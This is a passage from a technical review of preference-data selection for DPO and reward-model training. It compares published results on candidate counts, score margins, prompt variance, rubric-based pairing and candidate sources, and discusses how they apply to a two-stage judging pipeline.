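In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sampling more candidate answers. They used four generators, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B, with prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. After a reward model scored the answers, they used DPO to train each generator on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. They then measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

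Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 31.9 per cent with two candidates per prompt to 45.2 per cent with five and 46.9 per cent with 20, then fell to 43.0 per cent with 60 and 42.0 per cent with 400. Between five and 200 candidates, Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate rose by 2.5 points and those of the other two generators hardly changed.

To find out which positions in the score distribution work best, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These form 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each generator and trained 84 models. This table gives the win rates when the highest-scoring answer was the chosen output.

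| Rejected output | Llama | Llama Instruct | Mistral | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

Rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean score worked best for all four generators. It beat rejecting the lowest-scoring answer by 5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama Instruct, but by under 1 point for Mistral Instruct. The benchmark has only 805 questions, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. For Llama Instruct, rejecting an answer anywhere from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean worked about equally well.

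Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Pairs of extremes had the lowest training loss but not the best results, and they argue that wide score gaps leave DPO with little to learn. Their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss. DPO never uses those scores, so the derivation holds only if the generator's implicit rewards follow them. Another possible explanation is that the worst of 200 answers is often broken in an unusual way, such as being in the wrong language. Learning to avoid a mistake that the generator almost never makes would change little in its normal writing.

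This is consistent with Pace and colleagues' finding that labels kept getting more accurate up to 64 candidates, because two extreme answers are easy to rank correctly even when the contrast between them is of little use.

### The rule applied to ten scores

Suppose the judge gives ten candidates these scores out of 100:

92, 85, 80, 78, 74, 71, 69, 65, 60, 26

The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 17.2, so the target for the rejected output is 70 − 2 × 17.2 = 35.6. The closest score is 26, which is also the lowest, and the pair is the same as before.

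With ten candidates, the lowest-scoring one is always closest to the target. For another candidate to be closer, the two lowest scores' distances below the mean would have to add up to more than four standard deviations. The largest possible total for N scores is √(2(N − 2)) standard deviations, which is exactly 4 when N is 10, so the rule can only make a difference with 11 or more candidates.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a simpler version for smaller samples. The chosen output is still the highest-scoring of all the candidates, but the rejected output is the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. In the example, the rejected output scores 26 in half of draws, 60 in 28 per cent, 65 in 14 per cent and higher in the rest. The margin is therefore 66 points half the time and 32 or less otherwise.

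They describe the lowest of five scores as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but the simpler rule still worked. Win rates rose as the number of candidates increased from five to 200, except for a slight dip between 100 and 200 for Llama Instruct. However, using 200 candidates instead of five raised win rates by only a few points, and would require nearly 13 million answers for UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts.

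### Large differences or small gaps

Choosing the rejected output also sets the margin, and two results from 2025 seem to give opposite advice about how large it should be.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, favour selecting pairs with a large difference in reward between the two outputs. Starting from the Bradley-Terry model, they calculate how far a reward model's loss on a finite dataset is likely to be from its expected loss. This gap is smaller when the reward differences are larger and more consistent. In tests on three open models, filtering by this difference made reward models more accurate and improved the generators trained with them. The researchers report the same conclusion for DPO. Large differences may help partly because labels are more often wrong when two outputs are close in quality.

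Qi and colleagues favour small gaps but measure them differently. They calculate a DPO-trained model's implicit reward for each output, using an earlier version of the model as the reference. The gap is the chosen output's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. They keep the 10% of the dataset with the smallest gaps and use it to train a different model. The table shows the length-corrected win rate of a Tülu 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on each version of four datasets.

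| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The selected tenth of the data beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so part of the gain over the full dataset came from using less data.

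Much of the conflict disappears once the two definitions are separated. A judge's margin estimates how much better one output is. The implicit reward gap shows how strongly a particular model already favours it. A pair can be large on one measure and small on the other:

| Judge's margin | Implicit reward gap | Large-margin rule | Small-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Keep | Keep |
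| Large | Large | Keep | Drop |
| Small | Small | Drop | Keep |
| Small | Large | Drop | Drop |

Both rules keep the first kind of pair, in which one output is clearly better but the model hasn't learned to prefer it. They differ on pairs in which the model already prefers the clearly better output, and on pairs whose outputs are nearly equal in quality.

The training objective matters too. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on their selections, and overall accuracy was lower than with the full dataset in three of four cases. The small-gap tenth beat the full dataset in 11 of 20 comparisons (55 per cent), counting the total and each test category separately. Qi and colleagues report a share of over 67.5 per cent, which their published results don't support. A reward model has to estimate quality across all kinds of output, so clear and reliable labels may help it more than difficult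 comparisons.

The choice of model can also change the selection, because a pair that is difficult for one model may be easy for another. Qi and colleagues rank the gaps by signed value, so pairs whose labels the selecting model contradicts come first. If the model contradicts at least a tenth of the labels, the selected tenth consists entirely of such pairs. They are probably the most useful pairs in the dataset when the model is wrong, but the most harmful when the label is wrong, since DPO gives them extra weight. The rule therefore needs accurate labels, and a large margin between the judge's scores helps to provide them.

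### Moderate margins between good outputs

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that preference pairs worked best when a judge's scores for the two answers differed by a moderate amount. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO, usually on 30,000 pairs, and changed one part of the dataset at a time. The answers came from 17 open models, including the one they were training, and Llama-3.1-70B scored most of them from 0 to 9.

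Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 produced an average benchmark result 1.29 points higher than pairs with a margin of 1, and 5.42 points higher than pairs with a margin of 4 or more. Xiao and colleagues also found small margins less effective. When they paired an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one that was one standard deviation above it, Llama Instruct's win rate was only 34.6 per cent.

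He and colleagues blame overfitting for the poor results with large margins, but the mix of models may also have contributed. Answers from Phi-3-mini, one of the 17 models, scored 3.59 on average, while the other models averaged between 5.45 and 7.13. Phi-3-mini's answers were probably the rejected outputs in many of the large-margin pairs. The generator could then have learned to avoid that model's quirks instead of its own mistakes. If so, large margins should do less harm when all the candidates come from one generator.

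The chosen output's score mattered more than the margin between the chosen and rejected outputs' scores. With the distribution of margins held constant, pairs whose chosen output scored 8 or 9 led to results 9.35 points higher than pairs whose chosen output scored 6 or less. A pair with scores of 9 and 7 was therefore more useful than one with scores of 3 and 1. DPO does not use the scores, but it raises the probability of the chosen output, so it matters whether that output is good or just better than the rejected one.

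### Which prompts to keep

He and colleagues also selected prompts by the variance in scores across five answers from different models. For example, scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6 have a variance of 0.56, while scores of 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2 have one of 6.56. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard over prompts with higher variance. These low-variance prompts also did better, by 2.2 points on average, than prompts that two language models had rated as clear and specific. Prompts from longer conversations brought almost no benefit.

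He and colleagues suggest that low-variance prompts teach finer distinctions. But the variance limit also restricts the margin. If five whole-number scores have a variance of 1.5 or less, no two of them can differ by more than 3, so the filter removes the large-margin pairs, which had already performed badly. That can't be the only reason the filter works, because it still added about a point after the researchers had limited the margins directly.

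Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*. To train a model to answer questions about images, they kept only the questions on which four models disagreed, reasoning that these were the difficult ones. Both policies could be sensible, because the tasks differ. Many questions about images have a checkable answer, so a judge with the right facts can label a difficult one correctly. For an open-ended request, widely spread scores may mean that the request was vague or that one model failed badly. Yu and colleagues didn't test their filter separately, so the evidence for selecting low variance is stronger, at least for chat.

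### Which models should write the candidates

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a generator learns more from its own answers than from existing ones. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's existing answers, which came from many models, and then on answers Mistral had written to the same prompts. The same reward model ranked both sets. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.8 per cent with the existing answers and 23.7 per cent with Mistral's own. The average answer also grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and repeating the process over several rounds made the growth worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that a generator's own answers are so similar that they are hard for a reward model to rank.

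He and colleagues got the best results when they paired one of the generator's own answers to each prompt with answers from other models. Either source could supply the chosen output. This mixture beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the generator alone by 2.56.

The mixture worked best when an answer's source didn't predict whether it was chosen or rejected. In a further test on three benchmarks, the mixed pairs led to an average score of 29.39. The average was 23.37 when the generator's own answer was always chosen and 15.88 when it was always rejected, which is below the model's score of 16.87 before DPO. If one source always wins, the generator can satisfy the loss by learning to recognise the source. If its own answers are always rejected, it also learns to make its normal answers less likely.

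Poor choices of score position did little harm by comparison. Only one of Xiao and colleagues' 84 models finished below its starting win rate, and it fell by 0.16 points.

### Separate scores and the combined recipe

*AIR* also tested side-by-side judging, which is directly relevant to the first stage of two-stage filtering. The trained model averaged 43.45 across five benchmarks when the judge scored each answer separately, and 41.47 when it scored two answers side by side. Asking for an explanation made little difference (41.75), and the most elaborate version, with a checklist for each task, reduced the average to 40.33.

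In the side-by-side version, the judge still gave each answer a score from 0 to 9 and never had to name a winner. The experiment therefore shows that seeing a second answer can make scores less useful, perhaps through the contrast effect that Tripathi and colleagues measured. It doesn't show that pointwise judging beats pairwise judging in general, because it didn't test whether knowing which answer won a comparison adds anything to scores given separately.

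In another comparison, the simplest scoring method, a single score at temperature 0, beat the average of five random samples by 1.9 points and a probability-weighted score by 1.4. *TrustJudge* found the opposite, but it also moved to a finer scale, which may explain the gain. He and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-70B made better training data than a specialised reward model, by 1.4 points, although it scored much lower on RewardBench, a test of judges (84.0 against 94.3).

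Finally, they added the rules one after another, with 14,000 pairs each time:

| Dataset | Average result |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 34.03 |
| Side-by-side scores | 40.37 |
| Separate scores | 42.15 |
| Also a margin of 2 or 3 | 42.60 |
| Also a high score for the chosen output | 43.96 |
| Also one own answer and one external answer | 44.61 |
| Also low-variance prompts | 45.68 |

Together the rules added 5.31 points, nearly as much as the 6.34 points from DPO on the unselected pairs. Each rule's gain depends on the order in which the rules are applied, because a rule can only improve on the result of the earlier ones. He et al. report consistent results with a second judge and a second set of prompts.

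### Pairs that differ on something specific

A margin doesn't show what makes one output better. Yu and colleagues addressed this with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Essential criteria cover what a correct answer must contain, and additional ones cover useful detail. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the judge gives it 0, 0.5 or 1 point. An answer's score is the weighted sum. From 32 candidates per question, they selected pairs by these rules:

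1. The chosen output gets full credit on the essential criteria, with partial credit allowed on one at most.
2. The rejected output fails at least one essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two.
3. The scores differ by at least 5 points.
4. Up to four pairs per question enter the dataset, starting with the largest margins.
5. No output appears in more than two pairs.

Suppose four good answers score 14, 13, 12 and 11, and two flawed ones score 6 and 2. Without the last rule, the answer scoring 2 would be the rejected output in all four pairs. With it, the pairs are 14 over 2, 13 over 2, 14 over 6 and 13 over 6, so the generator learns from both flawed answers.

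Yu and colleagues tested the rules on their own benchmark by changing one at a time:

| Selection | Average result |
|---|---|
| All rules | 61.01 |
| Random margins of at least 5 | 60.76 |
| Smallest margins of at least 5 | 59.96 |
| No limit on reuse | 59.34 |
| No rule about essential criteria | 58.36 |

The essential criteria made the largest difference. Once the margin was at least 5, its exact size hardly mattered. In a separate test on three public benchmarks, selecting pairs with the rubric raised the generator's average from 81.14 to 82.69, while selecting them by outcome alone lowered it to 75.82.

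*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a stated criterion plausibly explains the preference. The method, CAPS, starts from a criterion such as "cite the relevant statute". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and several models supply 20 answers to each. The judge then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 for meeting the criterion and, without seeing the criterion, another for overall quality.

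CAPS first tests whether the criterion matters for the prompt at all. It divides the answers into those that meet the criterion and those that don't, and compares their quality scores:

d = (average quality if met − average quality if not met) / standard deviation within the groups

If the averages are 7.5 and 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 1. CAPS keeps prompts with a d between 0.5 and 2. Below that range the criterion makes little difference to quality, and above it the contrast may be trivial. For each remaining pair, it calculates an attribution ratio:

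attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the quality gap

If two answers differ by 6 points on the criterion and 3 on quality, the ratio is 1. If they differ by 2 on the criterion and 5 on quality, the ratio is 0.4, which is below the minimum of 0.6, so CAPS drops the pair. Something other than the statute probably accounts for most of the difference in the second pair.

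The ratio can't prove that the criterion caused the preference. In the first pair, the 3-point difference in quality might come entirely from length, and the ratio would still be 1. Wang and colleagues therefore use the ratio only to filter and rank pairs. They also compared selecting by one score with selecting by both, using the same pool of answers and Qwen3-8B as the generator. IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions, and PLawBench covers legal work.

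| Selection | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random pairs | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Quality score only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Criterion score only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| CAPS, with both scores | 35.00 | 47.89 |

In CAPS, selecting by two scores worked better than selecting by either one alone, the same pattern as in UnifiedReward's ablation. But the CAPS judge answered two different questions about each answer, while UnifiedReward's comparisons and scores measure roughly the same qualities. The same model gave both CAPS scores, so CAPS doesn't remove errors common to both. Each result also comes from one training run.

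### What the filters throw away

Filtering can remove difficult prompts, and this loss is the easiest to measure. CAPS produced only 2,000 pairs from about 22,000 medical criteria. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test of whether the criterion matters, because many of the criteria concern multi-step reasoning and apply only in very specific situations. The judging cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents per pair, close to the low end of Lambert's range for a human label. Removing the test lowered the result on a medical benchmark by only about half a point.

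Qi and colleagues' reward models show a similar loss. On all four datasets, those trained on the small-gap tenth were less accurate on reasoning than those trained on everything. On Skywork, accuracy fell from 83.5 to 61.4 per cent, mostly because there was less data, since a random tenth reached only 63.4 per cent. Selection lowered accuracy more on RLHFlow, where the small-gap tenth reached 69.9 per cent and a random tenth reached 75.6 per cent.

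A minimum score for the chosen output also removes difficult prompts. If the minimum is 8 and none of the generator's answers to a prompt reach it, the rule drops the prompt from the dataset, so the generator isn't trained on the prompts it handles worst.

Pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest can train the generator against good but unusual answers, which is worse than removing them. Suppose nine candidates have normally distributed scores, and a tenth is just as good on average but has an unfamiliar style, for which the judge deducts one standard deviation. The deduction lowers the tenth candidate's chance of the top score from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, and raises its chance of the bottom score from 10 per cent to about 34 per cent. The pairs would then train the generator against the unusual style about 22 times as often as in favour of it.

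Minority preferences become underrepresented when a filter requires agreement. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer a short answer and 30 per cent prefer a detailed one. If one random person labels each pair, 30 per cent of the labels favour detail. If three people label each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, the share falls to 7 per cent. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice would reduce it to zero. Filtering for large score differences can also remove these pairs as noisy, because a 70–30 split corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of only 0.85, although the disagreement may be real.

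### Effects on a two-stage pipeline

None of these experiments used UnifiedReward's procedure, so the effect of each rule has to be inferred from the procedure's steps. At N = 10, there is little reason to avoid the lowest-scoring candidate, since extremes still worked well with 20 candidates. With 200 candidates, the rejected list would contain 100 losers, and the developer could take the lowest-scoring of five losers picked at random. If the comparisons follow the scores, each loser is the worse of two candidates, so the lowest of five losers is equivalent to the lowest of ten random candidates, about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. That is closer to Xiao and colleagues' best position than the lowest of five random candidates would be.

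A minimum margin is easy to add and well supported. A maximum is harder to justify, because the damage from large margins in *AIR* may have come from mixing strong and weak models. With a minimum score for the chosen output, the developer would drop some prompts after a lost comparison instead of choosing a lower-scoring output. In the bicycle example, image A scored 90 but lost to B, so C became the chosen output with a score of 75. If the minimum were 80, the developer would drop that prompt.

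Choosing prompts whose responses have similar scores would give the pairwise comparisons more influence. Ties are more common among these responses and the judge's judgments are more often inconsistent, so the ranking stage changes more of the final pairs. This helps only if the judge's comparisons are more accurate than its scores.

Essential criteria could exclude some flawed outputs more reliably than the first-stage comparisons do. A comparison excludes the three-wheeled bicycle only if it loses to its partner. A criterion requiring two wheels would exclude it whatever the pairing, provided the judge counts correctly. The limit on reuse has no effect, because the procedure makes only one pair per prompt. Replacing the comparisons with a second, criterion-based score, as in CAPS, would take 20 judgments per prompt instead of 15, or more with repeated scoring.

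Selection by implicit reward gap would come last, after the judge has picked the final pairs. It needs only the probability of each output under two models, with no further judgments. It favours pairs that the selecting model ranks differently from the judge, so it would be safer to compare the two final outputs directly, in both orders, before applying it.

Adding candidates from other models carries the largest risk. Suppose half of the ten come from the generator and half from a stronger model, and each pair contains one from each. If the stronger model's output wins every comparison, all its outputs go on the chosen list and all the generator's on the rejected list. Every final pair then has the arrangement that left He and colleagues' model worse than before training. Pairing candidates only with others from the same source would put both sources on both lists. The scores could still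 favour one source, so the developer would also have to balance the final pairs.
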